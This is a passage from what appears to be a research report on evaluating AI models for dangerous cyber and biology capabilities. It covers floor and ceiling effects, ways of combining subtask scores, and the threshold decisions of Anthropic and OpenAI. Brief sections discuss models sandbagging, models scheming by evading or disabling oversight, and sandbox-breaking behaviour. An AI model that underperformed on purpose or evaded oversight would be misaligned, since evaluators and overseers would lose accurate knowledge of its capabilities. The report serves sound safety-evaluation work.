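The method worked well when a run counted as successful only if the model gave the correct answer at every milestone in the correct order. Nine of the ten actual success rates fell within the method's 97.5 percent confidence intervals. But when every run that ended with the right answer counted as successful, the method's estimates were consistently too low, and seven of the ten actual rates fell outside the intervals.

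The method errs because it counts only the expected route to the goal, and a model may take another. A programmer, for example, can often fix several faults in any order. Højmark and colleagues chose tasks with a strict sequence, which favoured the method, so they expect a larger error on complicated real tasks.

A developer might estimate that a model has a one-in-a-million chance of completing an attack through the series of weaknesses the evaluation's designer planned, but the model could succeed much more often by using a weakness the designer overlooked.

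The prepared starting points could also make the estimate too high. If an expert has set up the network neatly for the third milestone, the model doesn't have to cope with the mess it would have made while completing the first two. Evaluators can't assume that this error will cancel out the effect of the missing routes.

### Zeros at every milestone

Sometimes a model fails every attempt at every milestone. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that how strongly this result indicates inability depends on what an attacker loses after a failure.

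In one of their examples, a task has four milestones and the model fails ten attempts at each. If the milestones are equally hard, a model with an 8.8 percent chance of success on each attempt would fail all forty 2.5 percent of the time. At 97.5 percent confidence, the evaluator therefore can't rule out a success rate of up to 8.8 percent per milestone.

If every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, the attacker must succeed at four milestones in a row to complete the task. With an 8.8 percent chance of success at each, the chance of completing the task from any given start is about 0.006 percent. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that the attacker could make 169 attempts at individual milestones and still have at most a 1 percent chance of completing the task.

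If the attacker keeps the progress already made, they need only four successes across all attempts. The same test results then guarantee a risk of at most 1 percent only if the attacker makes no more than 10 attempts.

Keeping progress after a failure makes success much more likely over a longer campaign. If an attack has four milestones, each attempt at a milestone has a 10 percent chance of success, and the attacker gets 100 attempts in total, an attacker who keeps all progress has about a 99 percent chance of finishing. One who has to start over after every failure has less than a 1 percent chance.

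Real attacks often fall in between. A stolen password usually still works after the next step fails, unless the failure alerts a defender who changes it. A contaminated laboratory culture might set somebody back several weeks, but they would still have their equipment and most of their materials.

The guarantee also requires that the model has no other route to the goal and that, whatever has happened earlier in the attack, it is no more likely to succeed in real use than in the test. The test results can't establish either condition. For example, a model might fail on nearly every network but know one type of software extremely well. If 10 percent of companies use that software, the model could have a 10 percent chance of passing each of two milestones and also a 10 percent chance of passing both, not the 1 percent found by multiplying. Evaluators who tested the model on a network without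 that software would see only zeros.

### Hints from an expert

Evaluators can give the model a small hint when it gets stuck and a larger one if that doesn't help. The amount of help the model needs is a rough measure of how far it is from succeeding alone. Of two models that score zero without help, one might need a single reminder and the other detailed instructions at every step.

Phuong and colleagues tried to turn such help into a probability. When a model can't pass even the separate milestones, their method generates many possible next actions and ranks them by how probable the model considers them. An expert goes down the list and picks the first action that seems likely to make progress. If the expert picks the action in position i, the method multiplies the estimated chance of success by

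1 / (i × (i + 1)).

The factor is 1/2 if the expert picks the first action, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. The formula is meant to reflect how much information the expert contributed.

Højmark and colleagues found that this method underestimates success even more severely than milestones do. The largest possible factor is 1/2, so the estimate halves at every step even if the model's first choice is always right. For a model that completes a ten-step task perfectly every time, the method would estimate a success rate of about 0.1 percent. In the experiments, the estimates correlated little with the models' actual success rates, and Højmark and colleagues consider them unreliable for decisions about safety. They recommend adapting methods that engineers and scientists already use to estimate the probability of rare events.

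Hints are still useful even though this formula fails. An evaluator can report that a model completed an attack after an expert pointed it to the right machine. This often describes the threat better than an estimate of the model's chance of finding the machine alone, because an attacker may be able to give the same hint.

Hints could also help explain why a model stalls. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones until step 11 and then got stuck. AISI could not tell from the step counts whether the model lacked a hacking skill needed for the next step or struggled to sustain a long plan. An evaluator could start a fresh run just after step 11, with a short summary of what the model had found. If the model then got through the next step, the problem was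 probably the length of the task. A person could give the model the same help during a real attack.

### More attempts and more tokens

The simplest response to a score of zero is to run the test again. After 10 failures in 10 runs, an evaluator can be 95 percent confident only that the model succeeds less than about 26 percent of the time. After 100 straight failures, the limit falls to about 3 percent. Getting it below 1 percent takes 299 straight failures.

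AISI estimates that one run of 100 million tokens on its ranges costs about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another downloadable model. At those prices, 299 runs would cost about $25,000 with Opus 4.6 or $360 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Evaluators and many attackers can afford either amount, so a success rate of 1 percent could be a serious concern if failed attempts don't alert the target.

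Evaluators also have to choose how long each run may last. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) likens a small token budget to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. The researchers gave ten models up to 50 million tokens on each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks. All ten were still improving at the limit, which the researchers defined as gaining at least one percentage point for every tenfold increase in tokens.

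McFadyen and colleagues examined five models on The Last Ones, and three were still improving at 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview had levelled off after completing most of the steps, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off near the bottom. They think Sonnet 4.5 had reached the limit of its capability.

A low score that hardly changes with a larger budget is more convincing evidence of inability than one that is still rising. But McFadyen and colleagues caution that a score can level off because of the test procedure. A model might need different tools, or it might do better with several fresh starts than with one long run. In these experiments, models that filled their working memory continued from a summary of their work, and a bad summary could have left out something they needed.

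Letting the models submit more than one answer also raised their scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many academic fields, repeated submissions added about 25 percentage points when the researchers told the models whether each answer was right, and about 9 points without that feedback. An attacker can often get similar feedback in a hacking task, for example by seeing whether a password works. Somebody following a laboratory protocol may have to wait days for a result, and a failed experiment may not show which step was wrong.

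McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach only if the model solved it in at least two of five runs, so one lucky success didn't count. That rule is sensible for comparing generations of models, but an evaluator who claims that a model lacks a capability needs to know about even one success, because an attacker may need to succeed only once.

### Metrics that create jumps

An all-or-nothing metric can produce a floor effect even on a short task. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many "emergent abilities", which small models seem to lack completely and larger ones suddenly have, appear to jump because of how researchers score the answers.

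Their main example is arithmetic. Researchers usually count an answer as correct only if every digit is right. If a model has an independent chance p of getting each of L digits right, then

chance of a fully correct answer ≈ p^L,

while

expected number of wrong digits ≈ L × (1 − p).

If a model's accuracy on each digit of a five-digit answer rises from 50 to 90 percent, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 3 to 59 percent, while the expected number of wrong digits falls steadily from 2.5 to 0.5. A researcher who plots only fully correct answers may see a sudden new ability where a plot of wrong digits would show gradual improvement.

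Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the GPT-3 family of models. When they measured how far each answer was from the correct one, the apparent jumps in performance turned into gradual gains. When they kept the all-or-nothing scoring but asked many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. Some earlier zeros had therefore occurred only because the tests were too short to catch a rare success. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model's first choice among several options is correct.

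*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, argues that this explanation falls short for tasks such as modular arithmetic and translation between French and English, where performance still changes abruptly. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites work by Du and colleagues, who found that on some tasks models start to improve only once their general ability to predict text passes a certain point, even when a continuous metric is used.

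Before a model's success rate jumps, evaluators may be able to measure its progress with a finer metric that gives partial credit. If that metric is already rising, a zero on the all-or-nothing metric is a poor reason to expect the next model to score zero. The all-or-nothing metric still matters, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong and an attack that stops one step short may do no damage. A sudden change in success can therefore matter a great deal to the victim even if the underlying skill improved gradually.

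### Forecasting from partial progress

Forecasters can extrapolate from partial scores, though their forecasts can still be badly wrong. With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones, a 32-step range, rose by 8.1 in the 18 months between GPT-4o and Opus 4.6. At that rate, the average would have reached 32 in about March 2030, but Mythos Preview completed the range in April 2026.

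This comparison is a little unfair to the forecast because Mythos Preview had ten times as many tokens and still averaged only 22 steps. But the forecaster would still have made two mistakes that are easy to make: holding the token budget fixed when an attacker could increase it, and waiting for the average to reach the final step when a model can complete some runs long before then.

AISI has also fitted trends to models' 80 percent time horizons on its hacking tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

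The February estimate didn't depend heavily on any one model, since leaving out any single model gave a doubling time of between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That check couldn't show whether future models would follow the trend. AISI says it is unclear whether the two new models were an isolated jump or the start of faster progress. A developer that uses such a trend to argue that its next model will still lack the capability would need a wide margin for error.

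### What partial credit leaves out

A model that completes most of the steps in an attack may still be far from finishing it. AISI originally estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours to complete the 32 steps of The Last Ones. The best run before Mythos Preview completed 22 steps, but those accounted for only about 6 of the 14 hours. The remaining ten would take the expert about 48 minutes each on average, compared with about 16 minutes for each completed step.

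The results for Opus 4.6 also suggest that the later steps may be harder. If every step were equally hard, a model that averaged 16 steps would complete the whole range in about 21 percent of its runs. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps but did not complete the range in any of its ten runs. That would still happen about 9 percent of the time if the steps were equally hard, so the evidence is weak, but it fits with the human times.

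A high partial score can exaggerate the danger if the last step is decisive. An intruder who has explored a whole network but can't get control of the important server hasn't completed the attack. The same problem arises in a laboratory trial such as Active Site's if participants complete the early procedures but don't produce the virus. A low partial score can also hide a danger, because a model that fails at the first step might be excellent at the last, and an attacker may need help only with the last. Evaluators can test the steps separately, but they then have to judge whether the model and its user could combine them.

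Step counts also require the designer to know the route in advance. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that AISI built its Zero Energy range without deliberately planting any way to break in. The range represents the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research and has automated protection on its machines but no security staff. The model must obtain a stored form of the main administrator's password in the research part of the network.

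In December 2026, AISI announced results for three OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it could finish, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI had spent five months building the range, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used the range.

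The designers of such a range can't list 32 steps beforehand, because they don't know which steps an attacker will take. They could instead record how many accounts or machines the model controls at each point, but that count could miss important progress. The Astra models formed hypotheses about the protected services, ran experiments and built their own tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A model might spend hours on this work without gaining control of anything, then break in soon afterwards.

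A mistake in the network's configuration also made the range easier than AISI intended. It let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they still had no login details. They could skip breaking in from outside, so their success doesn't show that they could have done it. In the next version, AISI plans to start models both outside and inside the network. If a model scores zero from outside but succeeds from inside, evaluators will know that it might still help an attacker who already has access.

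## How are many subtask results combined into one decision?

If a model fails to break into a network from outside but succeeds from inside, the developer has to decide from these mixed results whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. A developer may have a dozen such results, some percentages and others experts' written opinions. People who agree on every result can still disagree about the decision if they combine the results differently.

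### Five ways to combine five scores

Suppose an attack has five necessary stages, and the model's chances of success at them are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. A developer that draws the line at 0.5 could reach either conclusion:

| Rule | Result | Has the model crossed the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Average the scores | 0.72 | Yes |
| Multiply the scores | 0.06 | No |
| Require 0.5 or more at every stage | Four stages out of five | No |
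| Treat 0.5 or more at any stage as an alarm | Four alarms | Yes |
| Ask experts for an overall judgement | Depends on the experts | Either |

Averaging the scores makes little sense when an attack needs every stage, because doing one stage well doesn't make up for failing another. A second model that scored 0.72 at every stage would have the same average as the first, but it would complete the attack 19 percent of the time, more than three times as often.

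The product is a better estimate if the model works alone. If a person takes over the fifth stage and always succeeds, the first model's chance rises from 0.06 to 0.58, while the second model's rises only from 0.19 to 0.27. The first model is therefore less dangerous by itself but more dangerous with that person, so a developer needs a threat model to decide which is safer.

Without the model, the person might have had almost no chance. Someone who succeeds 90 percent of the time at the fifth stage, but only 30, 20, 60 and 10 percent of the time at the others, would complete the attack alone about 0.3 percent of the time. If the first model handled the other four stages, the figure would be about 52 percent, provided nothing was lost when the two passed work to each other.

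Counting a model as capable only if it passes every stage suits an inability claim, because a model that can't complete one necessary stage can't complete the whole task. But each extra test gives a capable model another chance to fail by accident. If such a model had an independent 5 percent chance of failing each of five tests because of something like a broken tool, it would have a 23 percent chance of failing at least one. Evaluators should therefore investigate why a model failed a stage before treating the failure as evidence of inability.

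Treating any high score as an alarm can flag harmless models. If a developer ran ten tests, each with an independent 5 percent chance of a false alarm, about 40 percent of harmless models would set off at least one alarm. The rule can also miss a danger that arises only when skills combine. Goemans and colleagues include this problem in their cyber template as the interaction defeater.

Experts making an overall judgement can allow for things a formula leaves out. For example, they can discount a test they know to be faulty, or the model's poor performance at a stage most attackers could manage without help. But outsiders will struggle to check their reasoning, and a developer that wants to release its model has more room to explain away worrying results.

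### When one weak stage supports an inability claim

The score of 0.1 in the example supports an inability claim only if the attacker can't avoid the fifth stage or complete it without the model. Most attackers can write a convincing email themselves, but few can find a new flaw in a well-tested firewall, although some could buy one. Even if both conditions hold, 0.1 is too high to support the claim if the attacker can try twenty times.

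Multiplying the scores assumes that the stages are independent, but in practice they are often linked. For example, a carelessly run company may be easy to attack at every stage.

Such links matter less when the model is very weak at one stage. The model can't complete all five stages more often than it completes the fifth, so its chance of completing the attack is at most 0.1, compared with 0.06 if the stages are independent.

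A model that scores 0.3 at every stage completes the attack 0.2 percent of the time if the stages are independent. But if the same 30 percent of targets are vulnerable at every stage, and the model always succeeds against them, it completes the attack 30 percent of the time. A developer that bases an inability claim on several mediocre scores therefore needs good evidence that the stages are independent. A claim based on a single bottleneck doesn't require that evidence, but the developer still has to show that attackers can't get around the bottleneck.

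From the scores, we can also bound the first model's chance of success when a person takes over the fifth stage. The model fails the remaining four stages 10, 10, 10 and 20 percent of the time, so at most half of its attempts can include a failure. Its chance of success is therefore at least 0.5, and it is at most 0.8, the score for the weakest remaining stage.

### Capability graphs

Many threat tasks don't consist of a single row of necessary stages, because an attacker can choose between methods. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, represent this with a capability graph. Each point in the graph is a capability, and arrows show which capabilities depend on or influence others. They describe a capability evaluation as four steps:

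1. Use threat modelling to draw the graph.
2. Choose tasks that measure the capabilities in it.
3. Run the tasks, and turn each result into a probability that the model can do the task.
4. Combine these into a probability that the model has the capability of concern.

Balesni and colleagues say that evaluators usually do some of these steps only implicitly, and that they rarely draw the graph or assign explicit probabilities.

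The right way to combine the probabilities depends on the graph. Balesni and colleagues argue that a model capable of scheming must be able to recognise that someone with opposing goals has influence over it. It must also be able to think of and carry out at least one response: playing along for now, evading or disabling the oversight, or changing the other party's goals.

Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of having the first ability, and chances of 30, 20 and 10 percent of being capable of the three responses. If all of these are independent, the chance that it can manage at least one response is

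1 − (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.50,

and the chance that it is capable of scheming is 0.5 × 0.50, or about 25 percent. A developer that multiplied all four figures, as though the model needed every response, would get 0.3 percent.

The model will look more dangerous than it is if the graph's designers leave out a necessary capability, and safer than it is if they leave out an alternative method. If the designers had missed a fourth response with a 50 percent chance, the true figure in the example would be about 37 percent instead of 25. Balesni and colleagues say there is no agreed procedure for ensuring that a graph is complete. They also want the tasks to cover every capability in the graph, unless evaluators are confident that poor results on the existing tasks predict poor results on the missing ones.

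One cause can lower many scores at once. For example, a model might deliberately underperform, or *sandbag*. Ten low scores would then be little stronger as evidence than one, because they would all have the same explanation. Balesni and colleagues suggest training the model on examples of excellent performance, which should make it harder for the model to hide what it can do. They also suggest testing models at regular steps in general ability. If a larger model scores no better than a smaller one on a test where scores normally rise with size, evaluators should investigate before treating the result as evidence that the model lacks the capability.

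### From benchmark scores to risk

A developer who knows the probability that a model has some capability still doesn't know how much harm to expect. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried to establish part of the link between capability and harm for cyber attacks.

In their scenario, criminals send carefully targeted emails to get into a large company, install malicious software, and then steal data or money or demand a ransom. We can write the expected yearly damage as

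number of groups × attempts per group × P(entry) × P(malware) × P(objective) × damage per success,

where each probability assumes that the attackers completed the earlier steps. Murray and colleagues studied only P(malware), the chance that a group develops and installs the software successfully. Professional forecasters had put it at 25 percent without AI.

The study used Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks that records how long the fastest human team took on each. Murray and colleagues chose five tasks whose fastest times ranged from 7 to 330 minutes. For each one, they asked security experts to suppose it was the hardest task an AI model could solve, and to estimate P(malware) for a group using that model. The experts made individual estimates, discussed them in two groups, and revised them.

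The experts estimated that the leading models of late 2024 would raise the probability from 25 percent to between 30 and 35 percent, and that a model able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to between 40 and 65 percent. If nothing else in the formula changed, the increase to 40 to 65 percent would make expected damage 1.6 to 2.6 times as high. A model that also wrote better emails would raise P(entry), and the two increases would multiply.

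These figures are rough. Only seven experts gave estimates for all the tasks, and Murray and colleagues excluded the answers of two people who had misunderstood the question. The experts had 15 minutes per task. They saw the tasks in order of difficulty, and some felt this had encouraged them to raise their estimate each time. They also made different assumptions about whether the model could solve a task consistently or only once.

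The two groups disagreed about what the tests meant. For the 42-minute task, one group's final estimates ranged from 35 to 45 percent, and the other's were 27 or 28 percent. The first group thought many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that could solve such tasks would help them a lot. The second thought capture-the-flag tasks are too tidy to reveal much about real malware, which involves many connected problems.

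More scores of the same kind wouldn't resolve this disagreement, and Murray and colleagues conclude that building more capture-the-flag tasks won't help. They recommend using tests closer to the real activity, such as uplift studies, and combining tests that have different weaknesses.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies a similar approach to complete risk models. These often contain tens of quantities, and experts give a best guess and a confidence interval for each one at five levels of AI capability. A risk model with 30 quantities would therefore need 150 estimates, each made in two rounds.

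A simpler method would be to describe the AI model to experts and ask them for the overall annual risk. Krys, who works on the more detailed approach, says that in his team's experience asking about the smaller steps works better. He treats combining the answers reliably into a final figure as a separate problem. The final figure may be unreliable because multiplying the estimates also multiplies their errors. If experts overestimated each of the six factors in the cyber formula by 20 percent, the expected damage would come out at about three times the correct figure.

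Other researchers start from an assumed capability and estimate the damage. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* considers a scenario where AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop elite-level attack programs. That assumption roughly tripled the median respondent's estimate of the chance that a worm (a program that spreads by itself) would cause $10 billion or more in damage during 2026. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* does something similar for biology, using historical cases and expert estimates. To use such figures, a developer would still need to know whether its test scores mean that its model has the assumed capability.

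### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic had to decide what safeguards its new model, Claude Opus 4, required. The company's policy sets out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own standard of protection. Anthropic had released all its earlier models under ASL-2. Under ASL-3, it adds real-time filters that block help with biological weapons and protects the model better against theft.

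A model needs ASL-3 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. According to Anthropic, a model also needs ASL-3 if the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below that threshold, so inconclusive results count in favour of stronger safeguards.

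Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 describes most of the company's tests as rule-out tests. Apart from those aimed at the higher ASL-4 threshold, the biology results for Opus 4 were as follows:

| Test | Anthropic's criterion | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning to acquire a bioweapon | Uplift of 2.8 or less is acceptable; 5 or more adds significant risk | 2.53 |
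| Questioning by biosecurity experts | No fixed score | Much higher risk in some areas, but critical errors remained |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules ASL-3 out; above 80% rules it in | 83% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same as task 1 | 72% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Expert average of 22.1% | Above average |
| Questions about bioweapons | Match or beat experts on at least 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
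| Getting viral DNA past suppliers' screening | A workable design that evades several screening methods | No design succeeded |
| Four parts of LAB-Bench | Human level on all four | Three of four |

Anthropic can't have treated every high score as enough to justify ASL-3, because Sonnet 4 also beat the experts on the Virology Capabilities Test and the company released it under ASL-2. It also didn't require a model to meet every criterion before applying ASL-3, since Opus 4 missed several. Such a requirement would have been hard to defend. For example, Opus 4 did badly on the part of LAB-Bench that involves interpreting figures, but a person with a science degree might be able to describe a figure to the model.

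### The acquisition trial

The trial on acquiring a bioweapon was the only test in the list that measured how much the model helped people. Groups of eight to ten participants had up to two days to write a detailed plan. One group had only the internet, and others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of criteria.

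The internet group averaged 25 percent, the Sonnet 4 group 42 percent and the Opus 4 group 63 percent. Dividing by the internet group's score gives an uplift of about 1.7 for Sonnet 4 and 2.5 for Opus 4. All the participants still made critical errors, so a plan can earn well over half the marks and contain a mistake that would ruin it, just as the average hid the weak stage in the five-stage example. But an attacker with access to an expert might be able to correct that mistake.

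Anthropic gave a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative to the fivefold criterion, but the Opus 4 group would still have needed to score above 100 percent, the problem Ho and Berg noticed. They suggest that raw uplift may mean the difference between the two groups' scores divided by the higher score. If so, 0.8 is equivalent to a fivefold increase, which would have required 125 percent. If it means the simple difference, the Opus 4 group would have needed 105 percent.

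If scores can't exceed 100 percent, only the lower criterion, an uplift of 2.8, could have affected the decision. The Opus 4 group would have reached it with a score of 70 percent.

The trial was also too small to show which side of 2.8 the model was on. Anthropic gives the internet group's average as 25 percent, plus or minus 13 points. If the 13 points are the standard deviation among nine people, the 95 percent confidence interval for the average would run from about 15 to 35 percent. Even if the Opus 4 group's 63 percent were exact, the uplift could be from 1.8 to 4.2. The measured uplift was below 2.8, but Anthropic reasonably treated it as too close to the criterion to rule out ASL-3.

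### A precautionary decision

One team at Anthropic ran the tests and wrote a report, and another team criticised the report. It included scores from several versions of each model saved during training, so a high score from any version could count. Anthropic consulted outside experts, and then its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. They chose ASL-3 for Opus 4 without concluding that the model had crossed the threshold.

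Test results were only part of the reason for the stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that after releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to give its next most advanced model these safeguards even if it had not determined that they were necessary. It wanted them ready before a model required them and expected to need practice in running them. The report adds that models take longer to assess as they approach a threshold.

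Precaution makes sense when one mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model without the stronger safeguards would do 50 times as much damage as adding them unnecessarily. If the safeguards work, the developer should add them whenever it thinks the model has more than a 2 percent chance of being dangerous. Mixed results could easily leave the chance above 2 percent without coming close to showing that the model had crossed the threshold.

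Anthropic said it might remove the stronger safeguards if further testing showed that Opus 4 didn't need them. In September, Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) still described the safeguards as a precaution for the Opus 4 models.

Ho and Berg consider Anthropic's decision largely justified, because the tests made it plausible that the model could help amateurs but didn't provide strong evidence that it could. They also describe the decision process as rather opaque. But they found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published clear risk thresholds for their individual biology tests, which makes it even harder for outsiders to see how those companies combine their results.

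### Ruling out the other thresholds

Anthropic was more willing to rule out ASL-3 for Sonnet 4. The model scored 55 and 63.5 percent on the long virology tasks, a range where Anthropic's criteria call for further evaluation. The company relied on other evidence, including the opinion of Deloitte's experts that Sonnet 4 was about as capable as Sonnet 3.7. Sonnet 4 also provided less uplift than Opus 4 in the acquisition trial, but the trial used an earlier version that was probably weaker than the released one.

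The company also ruled out ASL-4, the threshold for substantially helping state weapons programmes with moderate resources, for both models. The models scored clearly below the rule-out criterion on four of six computational biology tasks. Many of their answers to the other two scored above it, but Anthropic found that models could sometimes get high scores by looking up or remembering published results, which the tasks weren't meant to measure. A biosecurity expert who spent two days questioning the models thought Opus 4 was unlikely to help experts to a worrying degree.

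Another ASL-4 test asked creative questions about engineering harmless organisms. Its designers expected human experts to score about 10 percent. Opus 4 averaged 45 percent and Sonnet 3.7 averaged 41 percent. Anthropic treated the small difference as weak evidence against a large increase in capability, but acknowledged that comparing each model only with the previous one can hide when a series of small improvements crosses an important threshold.

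Even the score for this one test depends on how evaluators combine repeated attempts. When Anthropic took the best of 30 answers to each question, Opus 4's score rose from 45 to 81 percent. The company preferred the average because an attacker could not tell which of the 30 answers was right.

Because Anthropic relies on overall judgement, its decisions to rule out a capability become harder to support as models improve. By February 2026, Anthropic was saying that confidently ruling out a different threshold, for automated AI research, required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

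## What happens when models score near the maximum?

A test has a *ceiling effect* if models of different ability all score at or near the maximum on it. Evaluators then can't tell which model is better or by how much. AI researchers usually call such a test "saturated".

If a test contains mistakes, the highest score a model can reach may be below 100 percent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OPQA, one of the company's older tests of AI research ability, included problems that nobody could solve under the test conditions. Some developers also call a test saturated once models beat human experts on it, as Anthropic did with the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025. Ho and Berg thought this was a mistake because the best model had scored only 43.8 percent, and they found it implausible that half of the official answers were wrong. SecureBio has since measured 57.8 percent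 for Astra, excluding questions the model refused to answer.

Near the maximum, a large improvement can look small. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's models look for 1,829 already published software flaws. Claude Opus 5.5 found 81.3 percent and missed about 340, while Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 percent and missed about 190. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results there. The two comparisons use different earlier models, and the second is one engineer's summary, but Mozilla has no fixed list of flaws, so its count can keep rising.

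Measurable time horizons have an upper limit too, because evaluators estimate them from the length of task at which a model starts to fail. The longest task in AISI's hacking suite takes an expert 12 hours. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six tasks of eight hours or more, even with the token cap. AISI says its tasks are too short to show how quickly the model's reliability would fall on longer ones. On the curve given earlier, with b = 1, a model that completes 12-hour tasks 90 percent of the time has a 50 percent horizon of 108 hours, and one that completes them 98 percent of the time has a horizon of 588 hours. Either model could easily succeed in ten out of ten attempts. METR says that its own suite of software tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A developer could use such a suite to show that a model's horizon is at least 16 hours, but not that it is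 below 40.

The argument that a model lacks a dangerous capability fails as soon as the model reaches the proxy test's pass mark, even if its score is still below the maximum. But passing doesn't show that the model is dangerous, because the ability tested is necessary for the harm but not sufficient.

### Saturation in biology

In June 2025, Ho and Berg reviewed the biology tests of eight AI developers. To their knowledge, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not disclosed whether they had run any, and Meta gave almost no detail. Benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of questions with automatic marking, made up four of Anthropic's ten tests, two of OpenAI's four and four of Google DeepMind's five.

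The three most common benchmarks were the Virology Capabilities Test, parts of LAB-Bench and parts of WMDP. Models had largely saturated the parts of LAB-Bench and WMDP. On most of the public biology benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined, models scored below human experts in early 2023 and clearly above them two years later.

Ho and Berg concluded that poor scores are reassuring but good scores are "highly ambiguous". A model might score well because it can help an amateur make a weapon, or because the questions leave out most of the difficulty. Ho and Berg gave more weight to the Virology Capabilities Test, which is hard and covers practical knowledge, but remained sceptical about inferring uplift from multiple-choice questions. They suggested that developers still use saturated benchmarks because these are easy to run and allow comparisons between models.

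OpenAI was in much the same position in September 2026, when it assessed whether Astra could help novices create known biological threats, its High threshold. It ran four tests:

| Test | Score that suggests High capability | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA with written answers | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
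| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to estimate an upper limit on what the model knows. This matters most on the tacit knowledge test, where Astra refused about 16 of the 60 questions. If OpenAI had counted those refusals as wrong, Astra would have seemed to fail.

OpenAI treats Astra as High because it passed three of the four tests, but calls this a precaution that laboratory studies might reverse. The company is considering retiring the last two tests in the table, which it thinks models may have saturated. The ProtocolQA result alone doesn't show that Astra lacks the dangerous capability, since an attacker who starts with a correct protocol doesn't need a model that can spot planted errors.

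### From "does not have" to "cannot rule out"

While models were failing easy tests, a developer could say that its model lacked a dangerous capability, but once models began to pass, developers said instead that they could not rule the capability out. Anthropic said this about Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High rather than Critical in cybersecurity, but on 7 August 2026 it said it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra.

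The first statement is about the model and the second is about the evidence. A developer could truthfully say that it can't rule out a capability whether it thinks the probability that the model has it is 3 percent or 60 percent. The statement is therefore useful mainly if it commits the developer to act. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

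Anthropic has moved further from clear-cut statements. *Section 2*, which summarises part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a policy the company adopted in February 2026 that puts less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on assessing overall risk. The assessment of Mythos Preview depended on judgement because the model had scored near the maximum on many of the tests. In September, Anthropic wrote that it saw "no indication" that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive cyber capabilities. How reassuring this is depends on how likely the company's tests were to detect that ability if the model had it.

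### How OpenAI reached a decision on Astra

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks that exploit them. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

OpenAI could not settle the question with its older capture-the-flag challenges or CVE-Bench, which it had retired because models were scoring near the maximum. On ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine V8 into working attacks, Astra scored 100 percent even at the lowest effort setting. But the flaws were old enough that Astra's training data may have included descriptions of them. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published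 flaw and used that instead.

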